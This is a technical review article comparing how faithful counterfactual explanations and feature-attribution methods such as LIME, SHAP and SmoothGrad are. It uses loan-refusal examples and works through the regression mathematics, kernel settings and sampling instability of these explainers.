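# Faithfulness of Counterfactual Explanations Compared with Feature Attribution

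## Two ways to explain a prediction, and what it means to be faithful

A machine-learning model turns an input, such as a loan application, into an output, such as an estimated probability that the borrower will default. Large models have too many interacting parts for anyone to tell by inspecting them why a particular application was rejected. Researchers therefore often explain a single prediction by treating the model as a black box, written f. They send it inputs, record its outputs, and build the explanation from those records alone.

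Feature attribution explains a prediction by giving each feature of the input (such as income, loan size or length of credit history) an attribution weight, a number for its contribution to the prediction. Counterfactual explanation looks for a small change to the input that would make the model give a different, chosen output. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects how the model actually behaves. Either kind can look sensible and still be unfaithful, and researchers disagree about how to measure faithfulness.

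### One refused loan, explained twice

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, worked with 71,938 loans from the peer-lending platform Lending Club, all for three years at 13% interest. On 70% of them they trained a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features, to predict default from twelve features. A simulated lender then refused every applicant with a predicted default probability above 23%. (Lending Club had really issued all these loans, so the refusals are artificial, though the data are not.)

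One refused applicant wanted a loan of $28,000. The attribution method SHAP gave loan amount the largest weight in this refusal, as it did in three others that the authors charted. The authors also found six counterfactual explanations for the same refusal. Each one sets only a few features to their average in the data, and all of those changes are needed for approval.

| | Changes that together turn the refusal into an approval |
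|---|---|
| 1 | Loan amount down $16,122 |
| 2 | Income up $9,065; lower end of the FICO credit-score range up 16 points |
| 3 | Income up $9,065; upper end of the FICO range up 16 points |
| 4 | Income up $9,065; credit history 92 months longer |
| 5 | Income up $9,065; monthly instalment down $540 |
| 6 | Income up $9,065; revolving balance up $4,825; use of revolving credit down 12% |

The weights show that loan amount mattered most, but not whether a smaller loan would have been enough for approval. The table shows that it would have been. An average income would not have been enough on its own, because income always appears in the table with another feature, and the procedure would have dropped any feature that approval did not require. Debt-to-income ratio and past delinquencies do not appear in the table. The model uses both, so they probably affected the score, and a set of weights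 for the score would quantify their effect.

### Where the two kinds came from

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, the older of the two best-known attribution methods, in *Why Should I Trust You?*. They wanted to help people decide whether to act on a single prediction and whether to deploy a model. LIME fits a simple surrogate model, usually linear, to the black box's predictions near one input and shows the surrogate's largest coefficients. A doctor might see that sneezing and headache counted towards a prediction of flu and the absence of fatigue counted against it. In one of their tests, a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism reached 94% accuracy on held-out data, but LIME gave high weights to words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.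 Nobody should deploy that classifier, but people could not have known this from its accuracy alone.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that six attribution methods, including LIME, share one form, in which the weights add up to an approximation of the prediction. Within that form, only one set of weights has three properties that they considered desirable. These weights are the Shapley values, which come from a rule in cooperative game theory for dividing a payoff among players. SHAP applies the rule to features, so each feature's weight is its share of the difference between the model's average output and its output for a given input.

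Counterfactual explanations became popular largely because of a law article, *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). It argued that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation contains no binding right to an explanation, and that people need one anyway. An explanation should help them understand a decision, contest it, and find out what to change to get a better one next time. None of these aims requires looking inside the model. In the article's example, a lender refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted the same applicant at £45,000. Martens and Provost had already explained document classifications in 2014 by finding the words whose removal changes the class, and Fernández-Loría and colleagues credit them with the first framework for explaining decisions this way.

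### Faithful, convincing, valid, stable

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the usual general definition, which is that a faithful explanation accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still uses this definition and notes the main difficulty, which is that nobody can observe that process directly. Every test is therefore a proxy, and different proxies can lead to different conclusions. An explainer that treats the model as a black box has access only to inputs and outputs, so in practice it can be faithful only to the model's behaviour.

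*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) points out that faithfulness also concerns the model, not the world, for both attributions and counterfactuals. A classifier may have labeled someone an atheist because of the word "Posting", even though that is a silly reason.

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's faithfulness from how convincing people find it. In their simplest example, a separate text generator trained on human-written explanations can produce explanations that sound right whatever the model did. They also imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because the better-looking highlights accompany correct answers, yet none of the highlights reflect how the model decided. They conclude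 that human judgement of an explanation's quality should not be part of a test of faithfulness.

They call this convincing quality "plausibility". The literature on counterfactuals uses the same word for something else, namely how well a changed input fits the real data of the class it should join, and from here on the word has only that meaning. The loan table contains a small failure of plausibility. All the loans have the same interest rate and term, so the amount borrowed fixes the monthly instalment. Row 1 nevertheless cuts the loan by $16,122 and keeps the old instalment, which no real application could do. The row does have validity, which requires only that the model really gives the chosen output for the changed input. (In this case the slip is harmless. Row 5 shows that a lower instalment also helps the applicant, so in a logistic regression the realistic smaller loan would pass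 too. A more complicated model offers no such guarantee.)

Wachter and colleagues searched for changes to law students' data that would give each student an average predicted grade. For one student, the search returned a race of 0.3, though that variable can only be 0 or 1. After they restricted race to those two values, another student's counterfactual had a grade-point average of −1.6.

A surrogate has local fidelity when its outputs match the model's near the explained input. Ribeiro and colleagues settle for this, granting that a completely faithful explanation would often have to be a full description of the model. But a surrogate can match the model's outputs while relying on the wrong features. Suppose a lender's model depends only on the lower end of an applicant's FICO range, and the explainer always moves both ends together when it perturbs the application. A surrogate with all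 its weight on the upper end will then match the model perfectly, even though the model ignores that feature. Treating matching outputs as proof of faithfulness therefore requires assuming that models with the same predictions use the same reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg list this among the assumptions behind existing tests, but don't defend it.

A stable explanation stays much the same after a small change to the input or a second run of the explainer. The second run matters for LIME because it fits its surrogate to sampled inputs, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found sources of uncertainty in that fitting that users should not overlook. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports that different papers refer to stability by that name, as robustness, or even as fidelity. A stable explanation can still be worthless. For example, some methods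 produce the same output after a researcher randomises the model's weights, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites them as methods that explain nothing about the model. A faithful explanation can also be unstable, since it may have to change quickly if f changes quickly around the input, as Subhash and colleagues note.

Faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation simpler than the model loses information, so the two must disagree on some inputs, and a search for counterexamples will find them. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore call for measuring the degree of faithfulness, which may differ between models, tasks and regions of the input space.

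### Two conditions that can fail a test

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, propose a testable definition of faithfulness. They define it relative to a model, a stated family of interventions (ways of changing the input or the model's internal variables) and a tolerance ξ. A faithful attribution has to meet two conditions.

- Agreement. Work out from the weights alone the change Δ̂ that an intervention should cause in the model's output. Then run the intervention and measure the real change Δ. The two must satisfy |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ for the interventions in the family.
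- Training support. The model's training must have covered inputs changed in this way. The paper calls this condition "validity", but it has nothing to do with the validity of a counterfactual.

Training support matters because a weight usually stands for what would happen if a feature were absent, and to measure that, the explainer has to replace the feature with something. A model that wasn't trained on blanks can only extrapolate when given one, so the measured effect may reflect the extrapolation more than the feature. A language model trained to fill in masked words has already processed many blanks. Madsen and colleagues argue that perturbation methods such as SHAP commonly lack training support on ordinary models, because the usual replacements (zero vectors, random tokens, arbitrary masks) lie outside the training data.

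They work at Guide Labs, which trained its own language model to meet such conditions, so the definition suits what they build. Still, agreement is hard to object to. Training support is more debatable, because the output on a strange input is still part of f's behavior, and a lender's model may well receive strange applications. But an applicant who reads a weight for income wants to know about income, and a number that mostly reflects extrapolation does not provide that information. This seems a good enough reason to keep the condition, or at least to report when it fails.

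The definition covers attributions, but it extends fairly naturally to counterfactuals. A counterfactual is a prediction about a single intervention, so one query to the model is enough to check whether the prediction matches the model's output. Training support is harder to satisfy because a counterfactual can include values that never appear in the training data, such as a grade-point average of −1.6 for a network trained on real students.

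### A claim about one input, a summary of many

If each of twelve features is set either to the applicant's value or to the average, there are 2¹² = 4,096 possible applications. A counterfactual is a claim about one of them. Exact Shapley weights average each feature's effect over all of them and summarize the results in twelve numbers. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (2024) calls explanations "statistics of functions", which fits attributions well because a mean can be correct even though no single observation equals it.

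Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give a credit-scoring example that makes the difference concrete. A short credit history and high credit utilisation together raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley rule splits the joint effect equally, so the weights are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5. Here is how those weights do on agreement:

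| Intervention | Drop that the weights predict | Actual drop |
|---|---|---|
| Repair all four | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Repair delinquency only | 3 | 3 |
| Repair utilisation only | 2 | 4 |

The same weights, correctly computed, are exact for one intervention and wrong by a factor of two for another. Suppose the applicant's log-odds are 3.5 above the level at which the lender approves. Fixing utilisation alone would get the applicant approved, but fixing delinquency alone would not, even though delinquency has the larger weight. The counterfactual "with normal utilisation, the lender would have approved" is therefore true, but it doesn't mention delinquency.

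Such omissions can mislead. In the law-school data, the final counterfactuals that Wachter and colleagues found for black students changed both race and the entrance-exam score, while those for white students changed only the score. A white student who saw only their own counterfactual might wrongly conclude that race played no part in the network's predictions. A counterfactual that changes race is evidence that the prediction depends on race, but we can't infer that race is irrelevant just because a counterfactual leaves it unchanged.

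We can't say which kind of explanation is more faithful until someone states a question about the model. Shanklin and colleagues argue this for attributions and for selected sets of important features, and think that a similar analysis may extend to counterfactuals. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and its form alone doesn't determine that claim. They prove that three common measures of faithfulness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Two of these are sufficiency, which is whether the model's score holds up when only the named features are kept, and comprehensiveness, which is whether the score falls when they are removed. If either of two faults is enough to get an application rejected, an explanation that names only one of them does well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness.

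They propose settling the question, as far as possible, by how the explanation will be used. US lenders must tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal, and those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored. A 2026 revision of the regulation kept this duty. The rules do not specify how to divide a joint effect. An applicant who wants to catch an error in their record needs to know that utilisation alone is worth 4, but a notice listing the two reasons with the largest weights would leave that out.

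*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) suggests asking whether each kind of explanation helps an observer predict the model's output on related inputs. This is close to a shared standard, and it at least allows a comparison. The answer still depends a lot on which related inputs are chosen. The Shapley weights above are a poor guide to the effect of repairing utilisation alone, but they give the exact effect of repairing all four faults at once, for which the counterfactual about utilisation gives no figure.

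## How perturbed samples become attribution weights

Attribution weights like the 2, 2, 3 and 2.5 in the credit-scoring example rarely come from trying every combination of features, because d features have 2ᵈ combinations. LIME instead fits its surrogate to perhaps a few thousand perturbations of one input, and KernelSHAP, the variant of SHAP for black-box models, works the same way. They differ mainly in how heavily they count each perturbation, and this difference changes the attribution weights even without sampling error.

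### LIME step by step

The LIME software has versions for tables, text and images. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) details the version for tables, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) details the one for text, and *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) details the one for images. All three take the same seven steps.

1. Turn the input into on/off features. In text, each distinct word is a feature. In an image, each super-pixel (a patch of similar neighbouring pixels) is one. For a table, LIME cuts each column of the training data into four equally full bins, and a feature is on if its value falls in the same bin as the input's. The input itself becomes a vector of d ones.
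2. Draw random on/off vectors. The image version switches each super-pixel on with probability 1/2. The text version first picks how many words to delete, with every number from 1 to d equally likely, and then picks which ones. The table version picks one of the four bins at random for each column, so a feature is on only about a quarter of the time.
3. Fill in the absent features with a baseline. Deleted words just disappear, and a removed super-pixel turns grey or takes its own average colour. The table version draws a number from a normal distribution cut off at the edges of the chosen bin. (It does this for features that are on as well, so even an "on" income is not exactly the applicant's.)
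4. Query the model on each perturbation. For a classifier, the recorded output is the probability of one class.
5. Give each perturbation a closeness weight, which falls as its distance D from the input grows. The usual formula is exp(−D²/σ²), where the kernel width σ sets how fast the weight falls.
6. Fit a linear surrogate to the recorded outputs by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients.
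7. Report the coefficients, usually only the largest few.

Step 4 takes most of the running time. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a random forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 perturbations in under three seconds on a laptop, but explaining a prediction by Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

Step 1 limits what the explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No set of super-pixels accounts for that prediction, because the tone is a property of the whole picture.

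Step 3 has many variants. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) distinguishes three common ones. The explainer can replace the features that are off with a fixed baseline, with values drawn from the data regardless of the features still on, or with values drawn to fit those features. The first two are more common because they are easier to compute, though they can produce unrealistic inputs.

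Mardaoui and Garreau show that, for text, the closeness weight in step 5 depends only on the share of a document's distinct words that LIME deleted. With the default width, the weight is 0.98 for a document that has lost a tenth of its words, 0.50 for one that has lost half, and 0.02 for one that has lost nine tenths. Documents missing half their words therefore still have a large influence on a supposedly local explanation.

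### The regression and its solution

Write zᵢ for the i-th on/off vector, with an extra 1 in front so that the first coefficient is an intercept. Let yᵢ be the model's output for that perturbation and πᵢ its closeness weight. LIME chooses the coefficients β that minimise

Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − β·zᵢ)² + λ‖β‖²

where λ sets the strength of the ridge penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution directly:

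β̂ = (ZᵀWZ + λI)⁻¹ ZᵀWy

Here Z has one row per perturbation, W is a diagonal matrix of closeness weights, I is the identity matrix and y lists the model's outputs. The model affects LIME's attribution weights only through y, and the weights are linear in y. The attribution weights for the sum of two models are therefore the sum of the weights for each, apart from sampling noise and any feature selection, so we can work out how LIME explains a complicated model by studying simple pieces that add up to it.

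For text the penalty hardly matters. Mardaoui and Garreau point out that the default is λ = 1, while the first term adds up 5,000 errors and a typical document has a few dozen distinct words, so they set λ to zero in their analysis. It can matter a great deal when nearly all the closeness weights are tiny. (The original 2016 algorithm had no ridge penalty. It selected a fixed number of features with the Lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and then fitted those features by ordinary least squares.)

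### KernelSHAP and SmoothGrad as the same regression

Lundberg and Lee call LIME's choice of closeness weights and penalty heuristic. They looked for the settings that would make the regression return Shapley values, and found that λ has to be zero and that a perturbation with k of its d features on must have the weight

π = (d − 1) / [C(d, k) · k · (d − k)]

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. This is KernelSHAP. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or d, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly on the original input and on the input with everything absent. In practice the software uses these two conditions to eliminate two of the unknowns and fits the rest normally.

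Unlike LIME, KernelSHAP doesn't weight samples by how close they are to the applicant. With the twelve features of the Lending Club model, an application that keeps eleven of the applicant's values and replaces one has a weight of 1/12, and so does an application that keeps one and replaces eleven. An application that keeps six has about 1/250 of that weight. Many more applications keep six values than keep eleven, but their combined weight is still less than a third as large.

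Another relative perturbs the raw inputs and has no on/off features. *SmoothGrad* (2017) describes a method for images that adds random noise to a picture many times, computes the gradient of the model's output for each noisy copy (how fast the output changes with each pixel), and averages the results. This needs access to gradients, but Tan and colleagues show that a regression on queries alone has the same solution. Add Gaussian noise ε with standard deviation s to the input x, give every sample equal weight, drop the penalty, and regress the output on the noise. With unlimited samples the coefficients are

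β = E[ε · f(x + ε)] / s² = E[∇f(x + ε)]

The second equality is Stein's lemma, a standard fact about Gaussian variables, and SmoothGrad computes the right-hand side. As s shrinks, the result approaches the ordinary gradient. For f(x) = x³ at x = 1, the gradient is 3, but with noise of standard deviation 1 the coefficient is 6, because the function is steeper over much of the range the noise covers.

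On/off weights and gradients measure different things, even for a linear model. Suppose a credit score rises by 2 points for every $1,000 of income, and an applicant earns $5,000 more than the baseline. The on/off weight for income is 10 points, the effect of moving from the baseline to the applicant's income. SmoothGrad's coefficient is 2 points per $1,000. An applicant with the baseline income would have an on/off weight of zero, even though their score would also rise by 2 points for every extra $1,000.

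### Weighting a sample is the same as drawing it more often

Tan and colleagues show that we can remove the closeness weights from the objective without changing its solution. Let P(z) be the probability of drawing the on/off vector z. The expected weighted error is

Σ P(z) π(z) · error(z)

Now define a new distribution P̃(z) = P(z)π(z)/Z, where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The same sum equals Z times the unweighted expected error under P̃. Multiplying an objective by a constant does not move its minimum, so the two regressions have the same solution, provided that we divide the penalty by Z too. Counting a perturbation four times as heavily, in other words, has the same effect in the long run as drawing it four times as often. (With limited samples the two can behave very differently from run to run, since a scheme with closeness weights may spend most of its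 queries on perturbations that hardly count.)

This makes it possible to state what LIME samples in a simple form. Tan and colleagues use the ordinary Euclidean distance between on/off vectors, whose square is just the number of removed features. Each removed feature then multiplies the closeness weight by e^(−1/σ²), whatever happens to the others. If all on/off vectors were equally likely to begin with, the reweighted distribution keeps each feature independently with probability

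p = 1 / (1 + e^(−1/σ²))

A narrow kernel means p close to 1, and a very wide one means p close to 1/2.

### An example without sampling noise

With independent features we can solve the regression by hand. Take a surrogate with an intercept, no penalty and unlimited samples. At the minimum, the surrogate's errors average zero and have no correlation with any feature. Because the features are independent of one another, each coefficient can then be found separately:

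βⱼ = Cov(zⱼ, f) / Var(zⱼ)

Suppose a model outputs 1 if features A and B are both on, and 0 otherwise. Both are on with probability p², so the average of z_A·f is p². The product of the separate averages is p · p² = p³, so the covariance is p² − p³ = p²(1 − p). Dividing by the variance of an on/off feature, p(1 − p), gives A a weight of p, and B has the same weight by symmetry.

For "A OR B", the output is always 1 when A is on, so the average of z_A·f is p. The average output is 2p − p². The covariance is p − p(2p − p²) = p(1 − p)², and the weight is 1 − p.

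The coefficient equals the average effect of switching the feature on while leaving the other features as sampled. Marichal and Mathonet (2010) prove this in general in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*. In "A AND B", switching A on changes the output only if B is already on, which has probability p. In "A OR B", it changes the output only if B is off.

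When p, the probability that each feature stays on, is near 1, the weight measures the effect of removing one feature from the full input. For an AND of two features, both weights are close to 1 because removing either feature changes the output. For an OR, both are close to 0 because the remaining feature is enough to preserve the output. When p is near 0, the weight measures the effect of adding one feature to an empty input, so the weights are close to 0 for the AND and close to 1 for the OR. The same feature in the same model can therefore appear essential or irrelevant depending on p, even if both calculations are correct.

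In the credit-scoring example from Shanklin and colleagues, short history and high utilisation contribute 4 only when both are present, so each gets a weight of 4p. The weights for delinquency and inquiries do not depend on p.

| Keep-probability p | History | Utilisation | Delinquency | Inquiries | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 13.5 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
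| Near 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | 5.5 |

The weights for p near 1 correctly predict the effect of repairing any single fault, including the drop of 4 for utilisation that the Shapley weights got wrong. But they predict a drop of 13.5 for repairing all four faults, whereas the real drop is 9.5.

### Three features, where Shapley values part from p = 1/2

In that table, the weights for p = 1/2 equal the Shapley values. This holds for any model whose features interact only in pairs, but not when three features interact. If the output is 1 only when A, B and C are all on, switching A on changes the output only when B and C are both on, so A's weight is p². At p = 1/2 that is 1/4, while the Shapley value is 1/3. The covariance of A with the output is 1/8 − 1/2 · 1/8 = 1/16, and dividing it by A's variance of 1/4 also gives a weight of 1/4.

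The Shapley value is 1/3 because, when the three features are added in a random order, only the last one changes the output, and each feature has a one in three chance of being last. Marichal and Mathonet derive the Shapley value differently, as the average of the regression weights over all values of p from 0 to 1. Here that is the average of p², which is also 1/3.

Neither number is a faulty estimate of the other. The surrogates behind them fit different parts of the model well:

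| Features on | Model's output | Surrogate for p = 1/2 | Shapley surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |

The Shapley surrogate is exact for the original input and the empty one, as KernelSHAP's infinite weights require, but poor in between. The other surrogate is off by half on the original input, but its mean squared error over all eight combinations is 0.06, against 0.21 for the Shapley surrogate. Its weights are called Banzhaf values and also come from game theory. Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Banzhaf*, built a regression modelled on KernelSHAP to estimate them.

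The text version of LIME gives each word in a three-word AND a weight of about 0.3 in a long document with a wide kernel, as calculated from Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas. This differs from the earlier values because step 2 draws the number of deletions uniformly. That is roughly like drawing p at random and then keeping words with that probability, but a single regression across all these draws counts values of p near 1/2 more heavily than the Shapley average does.

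The same arithmetic covers any model of on/off features, because we can write any such model as a sum of ANDs with positive or negative coefficients. For example, "A OR B" is A + B − (A AND B), which again gives a weight of 1 − p. Each AND of m features adds its coefficient times p^(m−1) to each member's weight, or its coefficient divided by m to each member's Shapley value. So the more features interact at once, the more the methods differ. For an AND of five features, the weight is 1/16 at p = 1/2 and the Shapley value is 1/5.

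Mardaoui and Garreau tested their version of this on a model that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or contains both "about" and "everything". They ran LIME 100 times with default settings on a Yelp review of 35 distinct words, and the coefficients agreed well with the theory. "Food" had the largest weight, the other two words had smaller positive weights, and the rest were near zero. But in a review that contains all three words, deleting any one of them leaves the output at 1, so an explainer with p close to 1 would give all three weights near zero.

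### What LIME's default settings measure

The p that LIME uses depends on the distance measure and the kernel width σ, which users rarely check. Tan and colleagues use Euclidean distance and take σ = 0.25 as the default for images. This makes p about 0.9999999, so nearly all the weight falls on the original image and perturbations that differ from it by one super-pixel. Lin and colleagues analyse the distance in LIME's popular implementation, which depends on the square root of the share of features that are on, and take σ² = 0.25 as the default for images. Both papers assume that all on/off vectors are equally likely before weighting. With 10 to 25 features, Lin and colleagues find almost no difference between LIME's attribution weights and Banzhaf values, which correspond to p = 1/2.

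The gap between these two results is easy to reproduce. Take an image with 20 super-pixels and compare a perturbation that keeps eleven with one that keeps ten. The closeness weight goes up by a factor of 1.08 in the setting of Lin and colleagues, and by a factor of nearly nine million in the setting of Tan and colleagues. Both describe their setting as LIME's default. (For text, Lin and colleagues use σ² = 25, which makes the closeness weights almost equal. Mardaoui and Garreau report that the code multiplies the distance by 100 first, so the real kernel is much narrower than that.)

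The weights also depend on whether the surrogate has an intercept, which Tan and colleagues leave out. For "A AND B", this changes each weight from p to p/(1 + p), which at p = 1/2 is 1/3 instead of 1/2. For "A OR B", each weight becomes 1/(1 + p), which at p = 1/2 is 2/3 instead of 1/2. At p = 1/2, the weights therefore distinguish AND from OR only when the surrogate has no intercept.

A change of kernel can even reverse a weight's sign. Lundberg and Lee use a made-up sickness score that is 5 if a patient has only one of fever and cough, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 otherwise. Adding fever raises the score by 5 when there is no cough and lowers it by 3 when there is one. The weight for fever is therefore 5(1 − p) − 3p = 5 − 8p. With Euclidean distance, an intercept and no penalty, the kernel widths that Tan and colleagues tested give these weights:

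| Kernel width σ | Weight of A in "A AND B" (equals p) | Weight of A in "A OR B" | Weight of fever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −3.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | −2.86 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | −0.85 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.92 |

The Shapley value for fever is 1. Lundberg and Lee found that people asked to divide the score agreed more with SHAP than with LIME. That may be a reason to prefer SHAP for communication, but it isn't evidence about faithfulness, since every weight in the last column is a correct average effect in the same model.

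Sign reversals also appear with real software. In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2016) explained decision trees with LIME and with the Shapley kernel, repeating each estimate 200 times. For a tree that used 3 of 100 features, the two methods gave weights of noticeably different sizes. For a tree that used all 10 of its features, one estimated effect had opposite signs under the two methods. Lundberg and Lee put this down to the kernel, which seems plausible, though LIME's treatment of absent features in tables may have contributed. Mardaoui and Garreau saw a reversal within LIME alone, in a document where the word "came" had a negative weight with a narrow kernel and a positive one with slightly wider kernels, including the default.

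### Why no setting is best for every purpose

A linear surrogate cannot match "A AND B" on all four combinations of its features. For any linear function, the value with both features on plus the value with both off equals the sum of the two values with only one on. For the AND, the first sum is 1 and the second is 0. The surrogate's four errors must make up this difference, so at least one is 1/4 or more. The sampling distribution can only move the error to combinations that it rarely produces.

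In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show that eight popular attribution methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and SmoothGrad, all approximate the model over some neighbourhood of the input, and differ only in the neighbourhood and in how they measure error. They also prove that however well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is another where its worst error is at least as large as the distance between the model and the nearest linear function. If the model is itself linear, that distance is zero and one explanation can be right everywhere. They conclude that it is futile to look for the best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood.

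I think that conclusion is right, but it leaves the hard choice to whoever runs the explainer.

An applicant who can fix only one fault needs the weights for p near 1, while a lender who has to divide up the whole gap between this applicant and the baseline needs weights that add up to that gap, as Shapley values do. Neither can tell which kind of weights they have without knowing the kernel, distance measure and baseline.

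## Sampling noise, unstable weights and selected features

LIME and KernelSHAP draw their perturbations at random, so two runs with the same kernel, distance measure and baseline can give different attribution weights for the same prediction. This variation between runs is called sampling variance. A user who runs the explainer only once cannot see it, and it is a more serious problem when the explainer shows only the largest weights.

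### How a deterministic model produces noise

A trained model normally gives the same output for the same input, so LIME's regression has no measurement error in the usual sense. Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025), in *Green LIME*, point out that the only error in a linear approximation of such a model comes from the model's nonlinearity. Because LIME samples its inputs at random, this error acts as noise in the regression.

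Take again the model that outputs 1 only when features A and B are both on, and keep each feature with probability 1/2. We can write its output as

z_A·z_B = −1/4 + z_A/2 + z_B/2 + (z_A − 1/2)(z_B − 1/2)

The first three terms are the best linear surrogate, with its weights of 1/2. No linear surrogate can express the last term, which equals +1/4 when A and B are both on or both off, and −1/4 when they differ. Over the four combinations, it averages zero and has no correlation with A or B. In a finite sample, however, the four combinations do not come up equally often. The last term then has a small accidental correlation with each feature, which shifts the fitted weights away from 1/2.

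With p = 1/2, equal closeness weights and no penalty, the standard error of a weight is about 2r/√n, where n is the number of samples and r is the root-mean-square size of the leftover term. For this model r is 1/4, so the standard error is 0.5/√n, which is 0.05 with 100 samples and 0.016 with 1,000. Features that the model ignores have the same standard error, so if the document contains a third such word C, its weight averages zero but still varies by about 0.05 from run to run with 100 samples.

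If a model is linear in the on/off features, r = 0, and every run gives the same weights once it has d + 1 suitable samples. When a model depends on an interaction between many features, the weights are noisier relative to their size. For an AND of five features, each weight is 1/16 and its standard error is about 0.32/√n, so at 100 samples the error is about half the weight. Matching the relative precision that the two-feature AND reaches with 100 samples would take about 2,600.

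The noise also disappears if the explainer tries every combination of features. The Lending Club model has twelve features, so this takes 4,096 queries with a fixed baseline, fewer than the 5,000 that the text version of LIME uses by default. Sampling variance is therefore mostly a problem for documents, images and wide tables, which have too many combinations to try.

### How much the list of features changes

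Users usually see a short list of features, so most studies measure whether the list stays the same. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) trained a random forest of 500 trees to classify breast tumours from 30 features. They then ran LIME 100 times on one case, using 1,000 perturbations to select five features each time. Only three features appeared consistently.

They also computed the Jaccard index, which is the number of features that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either list. Across 20 runs, the average index for the top feature was 0.61, so nearly four in ten pairs of runs had different top features. For the top two features it was 1, so every run had the same two, but their order varied. For the top five it was 0.59.

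LIME's selected features were much less stable for a model with more features. Zhou and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network to predict sepsis from 25 measurements over 24 hours, which LIME treats as 600 features. With 1,000 perturbations, the average Jaccard index for the top five features was 0.26 for one patient and 0.18 for another. Two lists of five that share two features have an index of 0.25.

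The amount of variation also depends on the input. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, all 100 runs on one newsgroup post selected the words "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom". For a random forest trained to imitate COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, 50 runs kept selecting the same five features, including race and age. The paper gives this consistency as one of two reasons to trust the explanations.

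The paper's results on synthetic data are a good reason to be cautious about that inference. A decision tree divided the inputs into regions, and in each region three of eight features determined the label. In several regions LIME mostly selected the features that divided the data and missed the three that mattered locally, a mistake that more runs would have repeated.

Tan and colleagues explained ResNet18's predictions for 100 ImageNet pictures, using ten random seeds for each, and compared the 20 highest-ranked super-pixels between runs. With LIME's kernel width set to 0.25, the average Jaccard index was about 0.4 even after 2,000 samples, so two runs shared roughly 11 of their 20 super-pixels. If a picture has 40 super-pixels, two random selections of 20 would share about 10. Two versions of GLIME, Tan and colleagues' own method, gave what they describe as stable explanations with 200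 to 400 samples.

### Why LIME was so unstable on images

Tan and colleagues attribute LIME's instability to tiny closeness weights. In their setting, with 20 super-pixels and a kernel width of 0.25, each removed super-pixel multiplies a sample's closeness weight by e⁻¹⁶, or about 10⁻⁷. LIME removes each super-pixel with probability 1/2, so only about 2 random samples in 100,000 keep at least 19 of them. A run of 1,000 samples will probably contain none of these, and all its random samples will then have closeness weights of about 10⁻¹⁴ or less. Their weighted errors are tiny compared with the ridge penalty, which has a strength of 1. The regression therefore makes all the attribution weights nearly zero, and the ranking depends on minute differences between them.

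Removing the penalty improved stability only a little in their tests, while giving all samples the same closeness weight helped much more at small kernel widths. Even without the penalty, a sample with three super-pixels removed gets nine million times the weight of one with four removed. A regression on 1,000 samples therefore effectively depends on the few closest ones, which are not enough to determine 20 weights. At kernel widths of 1 and 5, neither change made much difference.

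This diagnosis also depends on the distance measure. Tan and colleagues set the software to Euclidean distance, which they describe as LIME's recommendation for images. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) describes the image version with the same width but with cosine distance. Under cosine distance, a sample that has lost one of 20 super-pixels has a closeness weight of 0.99, and one that has lost half has a weight of about 0.25. (Mardaoui and Garreau's formula for text has an extra factor of two in the exponent, which is why a half-deleted document keeps a weight of 0.50.) With 1,000 samples weighted this way, the penalty shrinks the attribution weights by only one or two per cent. Anyone who gets unstable image explanations should therefore check the distance measure before blaming the penalty.

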